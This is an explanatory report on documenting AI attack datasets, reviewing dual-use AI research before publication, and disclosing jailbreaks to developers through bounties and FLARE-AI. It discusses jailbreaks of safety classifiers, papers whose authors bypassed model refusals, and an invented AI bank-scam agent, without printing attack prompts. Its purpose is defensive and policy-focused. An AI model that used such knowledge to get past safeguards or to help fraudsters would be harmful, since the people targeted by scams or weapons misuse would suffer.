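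The people who write the prompts also determine what the dataset lacks. Ganguli and colleagues found no attacks on their models' ability to write code, and Anthropic's staff knew of effective kinds of attack that the crowdworkers had not tried. A filter trained on this dataset might miss both. The card should describe such gaps in general terms, because a detailed list would help an attacker choose requests unlike those in the filter's training data.

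The card should state near the top whether the dataset includes model replies to the prompts. Researchers need replies to train a classifier that checks a model's answers, but not to train a filter for incoming requests. If the dataset includes replies, the card should name the model that wrote them. In Anthropic's set, 17,739 attacks (46%) targeted a single version of one model, so the set is not a balanced sample of how chatbots behave.

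**Labels and labellers.** The card should explain who judged the entries, what rules they followed and how often they agreed. Ganguli and colleagues warn that both their automated scores and the crowdworkers' ratings are somewhat unreliable. They also note that some attacks need expert knowledge to evaluate. A crowdworker may not know, for example, whether the chemistry in a reply is right.

Labellers have to read material that other people can avoid, so the card should describe how the team protected them. Anthropic interviewed specialists in content moderation before the work started. It gave labellers specific warnings, let them choose topics they could tolerate and suggested regular breaks. Reviewers, who read other people's attacks, could preview a conversation and skip it. They worked in a smaller group with a shared chat channel, and Anthropic paid them by the hour, at a rate of at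 least $20, because quotas can add to the stress.

It paid most of the people who wrote attacks by the set instead, at $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations. At two sets an hour, that is $15 to $19 an hour, when California's minimum wage was $15. Someone paid by the set has a reason to skip the recommended break, so hourly pay would have been better for them too.

In a survey, reviewers rated how upset they felt at an average of 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 4. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the 49 responses came from only 15 people and anyone who found the work distressing may have left before answering. Li and colleagues' ethics section doesn't discuss the testers' welfare.

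A data card should protect labellers' identities. Anthropic replaced names with numbers, which lets users keep one person's attacks from appearing in both the training and test sets. In a team of three, age and gender would identify people even without names, so the card should leave them out.

**Personal data.** Ganguli and colleagues searched for patterns such as phone numbers, addresses and passport numbers, removed every match and checked a sample by hand. The model had invented some of the details, including an address that doesn't exist. In their datasheet, they answer "No" when asked whether anyone could identify an individual, but they later acknowledge that the filter may have missed some personal details.

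An estimate of how much personal data remains would be more useful than a "No". Suppose the team reads 300 random conversations after filtering and finds personal data in 3 of them, or 1%. The 95% Wilson interval is about 0.3% to 2.9%, so a set of 38,961 conversations would contain between about 130 and 1,130 with personal data. The team can then decide whether to improve the filter before release.

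**Removed items.** The card should give the number of items removed in each category, the reason, and whether anyone kept the originals. Li and colleagues name the subjects of the items they removed but say only that there were "many". Someone who analyses only the public file will find few jailbreaks about weapons and could wrongly conclude that the defences worked well on that subject.

The card should assign each row either to testing or to training a filter, because no row can serve both purposes well. It should also forbid using the set to train models to produce more harmful replies, which would be dangerous, and treating it as a complete list of possible harms, which would be misleading. Ganguli and colleagues forbid both, but their datasheet omits the template's question about licences and terms of use, so the first ban reads as a request.

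**Versions and removal.** Anthropic hosts its dataset but doesn't maintain it. The datasheet gives a contact address for questions but announces no corrections or updates. That may be enough for a fixed historical record, but a person who finds their own phone number in the file needs a way to get it removed. The card should state how quickly the team will remove an entry and how it will notify people who already have a copy. It should also list the numbers of removed entries, without their text, so that researchers who get different results can check whether they used the same version.

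### Documentation that software can read

Search engines and training programs can't reliably extract a ban on training from prose. Jain, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) tried to solve this in *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* by extending Croissant, a standard format for describing datasets in a separate file. A Croissant file lists a dataset's creators, licence, files and structure under fixed names, so search engines can index the dataset and common machine-learning tools can load it directly.

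The Croissant RAI extension adds responsible-AI fields, such as the platform that labellers used, the dataset's known limitations, and personal or sensitive information. Jain and colleagues designed it around five needs, including labelling, legal compliance and safety evaluation. For safety, they expected creators to mark datasets of attacks as such and to record any restrictions on their use. MLCommons' *Croissant RAI Specification* names and defines the fields.

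Version 1.1 of the Croissant format, dated 29 January in MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026), can also record a dataset's sources and usage policies in a structured form. MLCommons intends this to let software enforce consent and licensing automatically, but enforcement depends on the program that loads the data. A company's training system could reject every file marked "testing only", but the label wouldn't stop a fraudster from opening the file in a text editor.

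In 2026, NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, requires datasets submitted to its Evaluations and Datasets Track to include a Croissant file with a minimum set of responsible-AI fields. Reviewers will see a flag on any dataset without them, according to Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026) in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*. Authors can fill in the fields with NeurIPS's *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor*, which has entries, missing from most dataset pages, for tasks that the dataset wasn't designed for and conditions under which it should fail.

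The rule leaves a gap for research on attacks. Authors who submit code or a software environment instead of a fixed dataset don't have to host one, so a program that generates thousands of jailbreaks could have less documentation than a list of 500 requests. Authors have to make their datasets available, so those with gated files should arrange access for reviewers before submitting.

Gebru and colleagues opposed automating datasheets, because filling one in is supposed to make dataset creators reflect on their choices. Croissant is compatible with that aim as long as a person writes the entries. If a language model fills in the limitations field, the file will pass validation without anyone having thought about the limitations.

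### When a dataset becomes training data

A public dataset can end up in the training data of models its creators never intended to influence. That happened with Claude Opus 4, whose pretraining data included experiment transcripts without the instructions explaining that the scenarios were fictional. Each entry should therefore carry its own explanation, such as "test request written by researchers", since a crawler may collect the entry without the card.

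In the later experiment by Tice and colleagues, invented documents about misbehaving AI made up roughly 1% of the training text, and the results were mixed. A single dataset would make up a much smaller share. If each of Anthropic's 38,961 attacks had 500 tokens, the set would contain about 19.5 million tokens, or 0.0002% of a training collection of 10 trillion tokens. That is about one five-thousandth of the share that Tice and colleagues used.

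Factors other than share also matter. The Claude Opus 4 transcripts repeated one unusual story many times, which may explain why the model learned such specific details. Transcripts of an assistant complying with harmful requests are also examples of the behaviour itself, unlike documents about misbehaving AI. Prompts without replies contain no such examples, which is another reason to leave replies out of a public file.

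Many dataset creators add a canary string, a long random code that appears nowhere else, with a request not to train on the text around it. It has two purposes:

1. **Filtering.** Before training, a developer searches its collection for the code and deletes every document that contains it.
2. **Detection.** After training, anyone can give a model the first half of the code and see whether it writes the second half. If the missing half has 16 characters from an alphabet of 16, the chance of guessing it is 1 in 16¹⁶, or about 1 in 18 billion billion.

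If a model correctly completes the dataset's canary string, it almost certainly trained on text containing that string. That text may not be the dataset itself, because people also quote canary strings in articles about them. A wrong completion is only weak evidence that the model didn't train on the dataset, since models don't memorise everything in their training data.

Filtering often fails because it relies on developers to search for the canary string. BIG-bench, a large public collection of test tasks, carries one, yet OpenAI reported in 2023 that parts of the collection had accidentally got into GPT-4's training data. OpenAI left BIG-bench out of its published results for that model.

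The position of the code also matters. Suppose a crawler splits a file of 500 requests into ten pieces of 50. If the code appears only at the top, a developer who searches for it will delete one piece and leave 450 requests. Putting the code in every row would let the search remove all ten pieces. But if someone reposts only the column of requests, or translates or paraphrases them, the copy won't contain the code and the search will miss it.

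A canary string also doesn't stop people who want harmful training data, and it could even help them find some, because anyone can search the web for the string. The researcher should combine it with a login requirement and not treat either as a guarantee.

### A specimen card

The laboratory, the dataset and the figures below are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name | ScamAsk-500, version 1.0, October 2026 |
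| Purpose | To test whether chatbots refuse to help with common scams, and to train filters that recognise such requests |
| Contents | 500 requests in English: 200 about parcels, 120 about banks, 80 about relatives in trouble, 60 about jobs and 40 about romance. No model replies and no jailbreaks |
| Origin | Three researchers wrote 360 requests and adapted 140 from public test sets, which the file names row by row |
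| Labels | Two people sorted every request by type of scam. They agreed on 460 of 500 (92%, kappa 0.89), and a third person settled the rest |
| Labellers' welfare | The lab paid by the hour, showed sample requests before anyone agreed to take part, and let labellers skip any request without giving a reason |
| Personal data | All names, firms and numbers are invented. One person read every row after an automated search |
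| Removed | 60 of the original 560 requests: 31 named a real person or firm, 17 contained a working jailbreak, and 12 described a scam that the police asked the lab not to publicise. The lab keeps the originals for auditors |
| Permitted uses | Rows 1 to 400: training a filter, together with harmless requests in similar wording. Rows 401 to 500: testing only |
| Forbidden uses | Training a model to comply with the requests; including the file in general pretraining data |
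| Known limits | One language, single messages only, no harmless requests. A model that refuses all 500 may still fail in a longer conversation, or may refuse everything |
| Access | The lab approves each applicant, who accepts the forbidden uses and agrees not to repost the file |
| Training-data marker | Every row contains a canary string and the words "test request written by researchers". The Croissant file repeats the ban on pretraining |
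| Removal | Anyone can report a row. The lab answers within five working days, publishes a corrected version, emails approved users and lists the removed row numbers |
| Old versions | The lab withdraws them from download but keeps their hashes, so that researchers can check which version they used |
| Contact | A shared lab address. The lab reviews the release every year |

The lab's decision to invent all the firms is the most debatable entry. A model may react differently to a made-up courier than to a famous one, so the test may overestimate or underestimate how often the model would help with a real scam. The lab could check this by privately running the 31 removed requests with and without the real names and adding both refusal rates to the card.

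## Who reviews dual-use AI research before it is published, and by what test?

Ganguli and colleagues regretted having to decide largely on their own whether to release their 38,961 attacks. A team facing that decision today can consult several kinds of reviewer, but most have another main job and often see a paper only after it is public.

### Five reviewers and their blind spots

Authors review their own work first, and they see all of it, including files they never mean to publish. But they want the paper to appear, and after months with the material it may no longer seem dangerous to them. They may also know little about what criminals can already do. A colleague outside the team, with no stake in the paper, can correct some of these problems.

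A university ethics board, called an institutional review board or IRB in the United States, can forbid a study. These boards exist to protect the people who take part in research. Under US federal rules, they should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge as research risks. A board could therefore check that volunteers had agreed to a scam experiment without considering how a fraudster might use the results. A jailbreak study without human participants may not go to a board at all. USENIX, which runs a leading computer security conference, warns authors that IRBs are not expected to understand security research well and that IRB approval doesn't replace the authors' own analysis.

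A company's internal reviewers have the most power of anyone on this list because they can stop a project before there is a paper. They also know things outsiders don't, such as whether a fix is ready. But they work for a business with a reputation to protect. Reuters reported in December 2020 that Google had introduced an extra review for papers on sensitive topics and had, in at least three cases, asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. Readers usually can't tell whether a company withheld a result because it was dangerous or because it was embarrassing.

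Conference reviewers can reject a paper or ask for changes. They are mostly volunteers who know machine learning well and fraud or chemistry much less well. They also often see a paper after it is public. NeurIPS, ICML (another big machine-learning conference), USENIX and ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing system for the Association for Computational Linguistics' conferences on language technology, all let authors post a paper online before or during review. A jailbreak prompt may already have been public for months when a reviewer asks the author to cut it.

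The hosting platform is the last reviewer. Hugging Face disabled GPT-4chan only after Kilcher had uploaded it. A platform can restrict a file only on its own site, and it judges an upload mainly by the file and its card.

### What the conferences require in 2026

| Conference | What authors must write | Who can reject on ethical grounds | Reporting a weakness to the system's owner |
|---|---|---|---|
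| NeurIPS | A checklist. A section on broader impacts is optional | Program chairs, in extreme cases. Ethics reviewers only advise | Authors should follow the owner's procedure |
| ICML | An impact statement, which may be one stock sentence | Program chairs, in extreme cases. Ethics reviewers only advise | No separate rule. ICML refers authors to the NeurIPS code of ethics |
| ACL Rolling Review | A checklist and a section on limitations. An ethics section is optional | ACL, with advice from an ethics committee on flagged papers | No separate rule in the call. Authors must follow ACL's code of ethics |
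| USENIX | An ethics appendix of up to one page, and another on sharing files | Reviewers, who judge the ethics of every paper, and chairs | Before submission, unless the authors have strong reasons to wait |

At NeurIPS, the ordinary reviewers judge each paper against the code of ethics and flag any that worry them. Ethics reviewers then each read up to five of the flagged papers during a main review period of 15 days and recommend changes. NeurIPS describes ethics review as help rather than punishment. When it has rejected papers for gross violations, it has given the authors guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit.

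Under the NeurIPS code, researchers should release models with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards, such as a code of conduct that users must accept. The code also bans circulating research that "builds upon or facilitates illegal activity". Read literally, this ban could cover any paper that includes a working scam, so reviewers presumably apply it more narrowly.

Dual-use review at NeurIPS depends on an ordinary reviewer noticing that a paper could be misused. But reviewers don't have to read the supplementary material, where authors usually put long lists of prompts. A reviewer could approve a carefully worded paper without opening the file that contains its attacks.

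ICML's *Research Ethics* requires authors to make a reasonable effort to identify risks directly linked to their methods or data, but lets them leave out speculative misuse of general-purpose methods. This exemption is sensible for a faster training algorithm, but a jailbreak researcher could claim the same exemption by calling her attack a general method for testing models. Reviewers have no category called misuse for flagging papers, and the closest is "Inappropriate Potential Applications & Impact", for which ICML gives the example of weapons.

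For accepted papers, ICML now publishes the version the authors first submitted, with its supplementary material, alongside the final one. If an ethics reviewer persuades the authors to remove a harmful transcript, the public could still read it in the first version unless the chairs made an exception, and the call for papers mentions none. Authors should therefore redact a paper before they submit it.

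USENIX requires authors to give reviewers the files needed to evaluate a paper, and accepts the paper on condition that any files provided at submission stay public. A researcher who uploads a working jailbreak for reviewers to check must therefore keep it online if the paper is accepted. She can instead withhold it and explain why in the appendix on sharing files. One reason USENIX accepts is that attackers could use a method before defences are in place. NeurIPS makes it easier to show reviewers sensitive files because it tells them to keep submitted code and data confidential, though it generally wants public links after acceptance.

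USENIX also requires the most thorough ethics statement. Authors must list everyone the work may affect, including themselves and society at large, and describe the harms they have reduced and those that remain. They must then separately justify doing the research and publishing it. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) gives worked examples of how to list those affected.

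Two of the conference's instructions apply directly to jailbreak papers. First, authors can't rely on an earlier team having done something similar, because circumstances change. A claim that similar attacks are already public can be part of the analysis but can't replace it. Second, authors must acknowledge that sometimes the most ethical choice is not to publish.

ACL relies more on its checklist, and its *Main Conference* call for 2026 adopts the rules of ACL Rolling Review. Since 2025, ACL's conferences have published the completed checklists of accepted papers (ACL Rolling Review, *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices*, 2025). Misleading answers can lead to rejection without review, and publication lets readers catch some that reviewers missed. In its *ethical review recommendations*, the ACL Ethics Committee urges ordinary reviewers to keep rejecting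 papers on ethical grounds instead of leaving all such decisions to specialists.

### Two sources of these rules

Partnership on AI, a non-profit group whose members include AI companies, universities and campaigners, published *Managing the Risks of AI Research* in 2021. The report asked researchers to disclose more in their papers and to make it normal to discuss the consequences of their work. It asked research managers to consider consequences earlier and to commend people who point out bad ones. It asked conferences to judge how well authors had engaged with consequences and to set up a separate review for risky papers.

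The conferences' flagging systems resemble that separate review, although NeurIPS had already begun asking for impact statements in 2020. Earlier review is harder for conferences to arrange, because authors submit papers when most of the work is finished. USENIX advises authors to consider ethics as early as possible, but relies on their word that they did.

Biology has dealt with this problem for longer than AI research has. It uses the term "dual-use research of concern" for life-sciences work that could be directly misapplied to cause serious and widespread harm. In late 2011, a US advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave key details out of two studies on how bird flu could spread between mammals. The government had no working system for giving those details only to scientists who needed them. The board changed its mind in 2012 after seeing revised manuscripts,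 and both studies appeared in full.

A 2012 US policy required extra review for seven kinds of experiment on 15 dangerous microbes and toxins. From 2015, institutions with federal money for life sciences also needed a committee of at least five people to assess such work and plan how to reduce its risks. A broader version was due to take effect in May 2025, but a presidential order that month told officials to revise or replace it.

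A list of known dangers is quick to apply, and a funder can check a project against it before the experiment begins, but it will miss any danger that nobody has thought to include. AI research has no agreed list, and a team with a laptop and an open-weight model may not need a funder, so a funder's review could miss its work.

In *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) suggest that review boards with a specific mandate assess how a new security model could spread and be misused before its developers publish it. A model that could sabotage critical infrastructure on its own would stay unpublished, and researchers would test it only in isolation. They also point out that AI models are cheap to use, while biology laboratories are expensive to set up, so fewer obstacles remain once someone has published an AI attack.

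### How *Science* handled the protein study

In October 2025 *Science* published *Strengthening Nucleic Acid Biosecurity Screening against Generative Protein Design Tools*, by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, a team led from Microsoft. Companies that make DNA to order use screening software to check each order against known dangerous sequences. The team used open-source AI design tools to produce more than 70,000 altered versions of 72 harmful proteins, on computers only, and found that the software often failed to recognise the corresponding DNA.

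Before publishing, the team worked confidentially with the software's developers on repairs. The repaired tools caught on average about 97% of the altered versions that seemed most likely to work like the originals. The roughly 3% they missed are a good reason not to post the sequences.

The paper describes the weakness, the repair and the detection rates. The sensitive data and code went to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation in Geneva. According to Microsoft, applicants state who they are, where they work and what they want the material for, and a committee of biosecurity experts considers the request. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a confidentiality duty. IBBIS sorts the material into tiers by how dangerous it is. The material can be released if the risk falls, or moved to another organisation if IBBIS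 closes. Microsoft provided money to run the system.

*Science* normally expects authors to make their data available to readers, but its editors accepted this arrangement instead. The arrangement solved the practical problem that had troubled officials in the bird flu case, and scientists outside the team can still apply to check the work.

The case was easier than many in AI. Relatively few companies make DNA to order, so the team could reach the people who had to install the fix. The danger was also severe enough to justify paying for an archive and a committee, which nobody is likely to fund for a paper on parcel scams. Ordinary readers still have to trust the committee, which may turn away some of the people most motivated to find mistakes.

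### What 54 papers on hacking agents reported

In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito (2026) examined how well authors review their own work. They studied papers that present AI agents for breaking into computer systems, something both authorised security testers and criminals do. On 8 June 2026 they searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, and kept 35 of 215 results. They then screened 186 papers that cited two early studies, one of them their own, and kept 19 more.

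Happe and Cito assessed the 54 papers on eleven points, which they took from the conferences' 2026 rules and the Menlo Report, a 2012 statement of ethical principles for computer research published by the US Department of Homeland Security. Happe scored every paper and discussed difficult cases with Cito. Two language models scored the papers again with the same instructions, and both researchers reviewed every disagreement.

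Of the 54 papers, 31 (57%) recognised that someone could misuse the work, and 8 (15%) reported a concrete countermeasure. A countermeasure counted as concrete if the authors reported a vulnerability or a bypassed safeguard to the people responsible, restricted release for security reasons, or gave defenders advice specific to AI attackers. Seven of the 8 papers were among the 31, so the other 24 recognised the risk of misuse without reporting a concrete countermeasure. Counting general advice, such as keeping systems well secured, raises the total from 8 papers to 17.

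Authors were much better at protecting their own laboratories. In 49 papers (91%) they described at least one control, such as running the agent in an isolated system or having a person approve its commands. These controls prevent accidents during the experiment, but a criminal who downloads the agent can remove them. Nine papers described bypassing a model's refusals, and none mentioned reporting the bypass to the model's developer.

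Half of the papers (27) released code or included offensive prompts, and half did neither. Among those that did neither, withholding was the only concrete countermeasure that Happe and Cito found, and only four of these papers said they withheld or restricted code for security reasons. The other 23 didn't mention release, and the researchers may just never have tidied up the code. Researchers who withhold material could still tell defenders how to detect the attack, but few in this group did so, even in general terms.

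The papers that released material acknowledged its danger more often (19 of 27) than those that did not release it (12 of 27). A paragraph about misuse is therefore poor evidence that a paper restricted anything.

The audit covers only what papers report, so some authors may have taken precautions they did not mention. Most of the papers also predate the 2026 rules. Happe and Cito doubt that those rules will close the gap, because authors can satisfy most of them by describing possible harms. Of the six security conferences they compared, only USENIX unconditionally requires authors to discuss mitigations, and it also lets them list harms they have not mitigated. Happe and Cito want conferences to ask specifically about release, bypassed safeguards and advice for defenders.

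### A test with six questions

A reviewer needs questions whose answers can change the decision. The six below overlap with the factors MLCommons used and add another, the benefit to defenders.

| Question | What the reviewer should find out | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| How severe is the harm? | The worst realistic outcome, and how many people it could affect | Deaths, or damage that nobody can repair |
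| How much uplift does it add? | What readers could do that they can't do with public material | The paper saves an attacker skill, time or money |
| Who can act on it? | The skill, equipment and money an attacker would need | A beginner could use it the same day |
| Can anyone fix it? | Who would make the repair, how long it would take, and whether it would reach every copy | Open-weight models, or no responsible owner |
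| Can the authors take it back? | Whether people will copy the material | Almost always, for anything public |
| Do defenders need it? | A particular group, and what it would do with the material | Nobody can name one, or the group could get it privately |

The reviewer answers the questions separately for each part of the publication. The answers then lead to a decision:

1. If the worst outcome is mass death, a specialist in that danger answers the remaining questions. If nobody suitable is available, the material waits.
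2. If a part adds no meaningful uplift, the authors publish it.
3. If it adds uplift and someone can fix the weakness, the authors wait for the repair.
4. If nobody can fix it, they publish only what defenders need and can't get privately. The rest goes to a third party or stays with the team.
5. If the reviewers can't agree, the authors start with restricted access.

The answers are still judgements, and authors who want to publish have a motive to give a low estimate of the uplift. Two people outside the team should answer separately and then compare their answers. A large difference shows which fact the authors need to check.

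### Applying the test to an invented paper

Suppose a university team builds an AI agent that phones people, poses as their bank and asks for the security code the bank has just texted them. The university's ethics board approves a trial with 200 volunteers, who know they may receive a simulated scam call. Thirty of them (15%, interval 11% to 21%) read out the code. The team wants to publish the result along with a description of the agent, its software, the recordings, and a list of signs a bank could use to recognise such calls.

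The harm is serious because victims can lose their savings, but limited because banks sometimes refund them. The uplift depends on whether the reviewer looks at success per call or victims per day. Suppose that outside the trial a human fraudster makes 60 calls a day and succeeds with 3%, or 1.8 people, while the agent makes 2,000 calls and succeeds with 1%, or 20 people. The agent is a third as effective per call but defrauds about 11 times as many people per day. That increase comes from the software, because fraudsters already know the trick.

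Anyone able to rent a phone line could run the finished software, but rebuilding it from a general description would take a competent programmer. If the agent uses a company's private model, the company can try to block the calls. If it uses an open-weight model, the remaining fix is for banks to stop relying on codes that customers can read aloud, which may take years.

| Part | Decision | Main reason |
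|---|---|---|
| Result and success rate | Publish | Fraudsters gain little, and banks can use it to justify changing their systems |
| Description of the agent | Publish in general terms, without the wording of the calls | Other researchers need to understand the experiment |
| Signs of a fake call | Give to banks first, then publish the ones customers can use | Fraudsters would change whatever the list mentions |
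| Recordings | Share with banks under an agreement, if the volunteers consent | Banks can use them to train detectors |
| Software | Leave with a third party for audits | It supplies nearly all the uplift, and no defender needs it to be public |

The hardest decision is how much of the list of signs to publish immediately. A consumer group could reasonably argue for publishing all of it, since customers are the ones answering the phone. The team could ask a bank's fraud investigators which signs a caller could easily hide, and keep only those private for a while.

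The ethics board's approval would not have settled any of this, because the trial treated its volunteers properly regardless of what the team later did with the software. A conference reviewer might have flagged the paper, but only after the team had written the agent and perhaps posted the code.

### A report that never appeared

Reviewers can also stop research for reasons unrelated to safety. In October 2024, about 40 AI researchers spent two days attacking AI systems at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, ran the exercise with Humane Intelligence, a company that tests AI for safety. The systems included Meta's Llama and a commercial generator of video avatars, and company representatives attended. Participants found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Political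 pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*.

NIST never published the finished report. One of the participants confirmed this in a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), and invited readers to draw their own conclusions from the date, January 2025, when the US government changed hands. Among the people who spoke to the magazine WIRED, most of them anonymously, several said that officials withheld the report to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said that releasing such studies had already been very difficult under President Biden. NIST and the Department of Commerce declined to comment.

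The evidence for a political motive is therefore one-sided, and the report may have had other problems. But The Decoder mentions no official claim that the report was too dangerous to publish. In July 2025 the new administration called for the same kind of testing in its AI plan, which makes a safety objection to the whole report less likely.

The six questions would have supported withholding the 139 methods until the companies had fixed what they could, but not withholding everything. The participants also reported that some risk categories in NIST's testing framework were too vague to be useful. Publishing that criticism would not have helped an attacker, and anyone using the framework would have wanted to know it.

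A review process can make this kind of suppression harder by requiring a written record of why each part was withheld, who decided, and when the decision will be reviewed. The record can leave out the dangerous details. If officials had been required to explain in writing why the comments on their framework were hazardous, they would have had to either publish the comments or record a plainly bad reason.

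## When should the developer be told first, and through what channel?

Company representatives attended the exercise in Arlington, but most researchers who find a jailbreak have to work out for themselves whom to tell. Software security researchers have for decades followed a routine called coordinated disclosure, in which the finder of a flaw tells the affected developer first and publishes after an agreed delay. AI companies have adopted parts of this routine for jailbreaks, but their versions rarely allow the finder to publish.

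### The software routine

Suppose a researcher finds that a login program, which several online shops use, lets strangers into other people's accounts. She and the program's maker would go through four steps:

1. **Report.** On 1 March she sends the maker a description of the flaw and the steps to reproduce it.
2. **Embargo.** They agree that neither will publish for 90 days, until 30 May. She can still warn the shops in confidence.
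3. **Fix.** The maker repairs the program and sends out an update on 10 May.
4. **Advisory.** The maker publishes a notice that names the faulty versions and the update that replaces them. The researcher publishes her own account and gets credit for the find.

A disclosure deadline gives the developer time to fix the flaw and lets the researcher publish after that date even if the developer has done nothing. Without one, a developer could keep a flaw secret forever by never fixing it.

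When a flaw affects many products, the finder may not know everyone who needs to hear about it. She can report it to a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. Since 1988, CERT/CC has accepted reports, arranged fixes among the affected companies and published advisories once the fixes were out (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, 2026). CERT/CC can also give a flaw a number in the CVE system, a public catalogue that lets everyone refer to the flaw by the same name.

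### Where AI differs

*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) argued that the reporting of harm from AI was largely improvised, and proposed a version of software's disclosure routine for machine learning. Unlike a login program that admits strangers, a chatbot that writes an insulting poem is faulty only if a rule forbids it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) accordingly defines a flaw as conditions or behaviour that allow someone to violate an explicit or implicit policy. A researcher who reports a jailbreak should therefore state which rule the model broke.

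A jailbreak may work on many companies' models. When researchers asked Longpre and colleagues where to report such a flaw, the answer was often several places, each with its own form. Notifying a dozen organisations could take a day or more, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026). If the researcher tells only one company, the others stay exposed. The first company to fix the flaw also can't safely publish the details until the others have fixed it.

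A repair may be only partial. The parcel-scam researcher's jailbreak succeeded in 42 of 200 attempts. Suppose that after the developer adjusts its filter, it succeeds in 4 of 200, or 2% (interval 1% to 5%). That is a large improvement, but a fraudster who tries 100 times still has about an 87% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰), if the tries are independent. A stricter filter would block more honest customers. Anthropic describes this trade-off for its cybersecurity filters on Claude Fable 5, which it set to block some harmless requests to catch more dangerous ones.

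Companies and researchers disagree about how hard these repairs are. Google says that fixing such issues takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both could be right, since a reported technique is much easier to block than one nobody has reported yet.

Nobody can recall downloaded copies of an open-weight model, so anyone running one depends on its original safeguards and any they add. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that open-weight models were generally easier to manipulate than closed ones in tests by Gray Swan, an AI safety company. A warning about an open-weight model therefore has to reach the companies that host it as well as the developer.

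### Where a jailbreak report can go in late 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Both run bug bounties that pay outsiders for finding jailbreaks that obtain help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Participants have to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which forbids them to pass on what they learn.

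| Channel | Who can use it | What the researcher can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's weapons bounty | Applicants whom OpenAI accepts and who sign an NDA | Publish only with OpenAI's consent |
| Anthropic's weapons bounty | Applicants whom Anthropic accepts and who sign an NDA | Publish only with Anthropic's consent, even after a repair |
| Anthropic's cyber jailbreak channel for Fable 5 | Anyone, without an NDA or payment | Publish once Anthropic has agreed the timing, and tell other affected developers |
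| Google's feedback buttons and legal form | Any user | Hope that somebody reads it, as neither has a place to describe the method |
| SpaceXAI's safety email address | Anyone | Wait for a reply |

Anthropic's weapons bounty covers only jailbreaks of its Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters on requests and replies. Anthropic sets awards at its sole discretion, on a sliding scale that follows an internal rubric. It is more generous about ordinary software flaws, where it says it supports researchers' right to publish. Longpre and colleagues list Anthropic's software bounty among the 9 of 12 reporting systems that allow publication. Someone who saw only that list could easily assume that the same terms apply to jailbreaks.

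Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. Google's programme accepts three of the four kinds of prompt attack it defines and directs complaints about harmful content elsewhere. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the alternatives, they received no acknowledgement after giving a reply a thumbs-down. The legal form includes a warning that submitting it doesn't guarantee any action.

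In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He got only an automated response. One email can't show how the company treats reports in general, but the finding was severe and he sent it to the address the company recommends.

None of these channels fits the parcel-scam researcher's case. Her jailbreak doesn't involve weapons, and Anthropic excludes scams without malware from the scope of its cybersecurity filters. If the chatbot were OpenAI's, she could use the company's form for reporting content, which accepts safety incidents but doesn't provide for publication.

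### One report for many recipients

FLARE-AI, the tool that Longpre and colleagues built, is meant to spare researchers most of this searching. Anyone can use it to report any kind of flaw in any general-purpose AI system. The form starts with a few questions that classify the problem, then shows only the fields that apply. There are up to 30 fields, six of them compulsory. The tool turns the answers into a machine-readable file and suggests which developers, coordinators and incident databases should get it. The researcher chooses among them, or downloads the file and sends it herself.

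If a researcher reports to CERT/CC, the report enters the system it already uses for software flaws. CERT/CC's specialists review it and, if they think it warrants action, arrange disclosure with the affected developers and with companies that have built the model into their products. They can also issue CVE numbers and public notes, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*.

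Possessing sexual material involving children can be a crime whatever the motive, so the FLARE-AI form asks about it at the start and directs the reporter to the authorities instead of accepting it. Only one of the 12 systems in the survey gave any guidance on this.

When Zhu and colleagues released the tool in July 2026, they called it a demo that delivered reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. A researcher who uses it should check which organisations received her report and send the developer a copy herself. She should include the exact model version, the product or website through which she accessed it, and her country at the time. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need these details to fix a problem, but most forms ask only for the model's name.

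### Do the agreements silence researchers?

Barton-Cooper and Gleave object most strongly to NDAs without an end date. Anthropic's weapons programme bars participants from discussing jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", elsewhere without its consent. OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, replies, findings and communications. If a jailbreak works on several companies' models, a researcher who reports it to one of them may not be free to warn the others.

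They also argue that such terms drive people away from the official channels. Some jailbreakers post their findings on social media instead. Commenters on a technology forum criticised OpenAI's NDA for its GPT-5.5 biology bounty, and one wrote that the work suited their interests but signing was "a lot to ask". We can't tell from a few comments how many skilled testers stay away, and the companies haven't published figures on this.

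Companies have the strongest case for confidentiality before they have fixed the flaw, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept. If a jailbreak for weapons advice leaks early, it could help someone obtain that advice. Anthropic has used a bounty to test filters that it had not yet deployed, and a participant who publicly described the filters' weaknesses would have given attackers a head start. Even a "resolved" jailbreak may work again after rewording, or work unchanged on another company's model, so there is a case for keeping jailbreaks secret for longer than ordinary software flaws.

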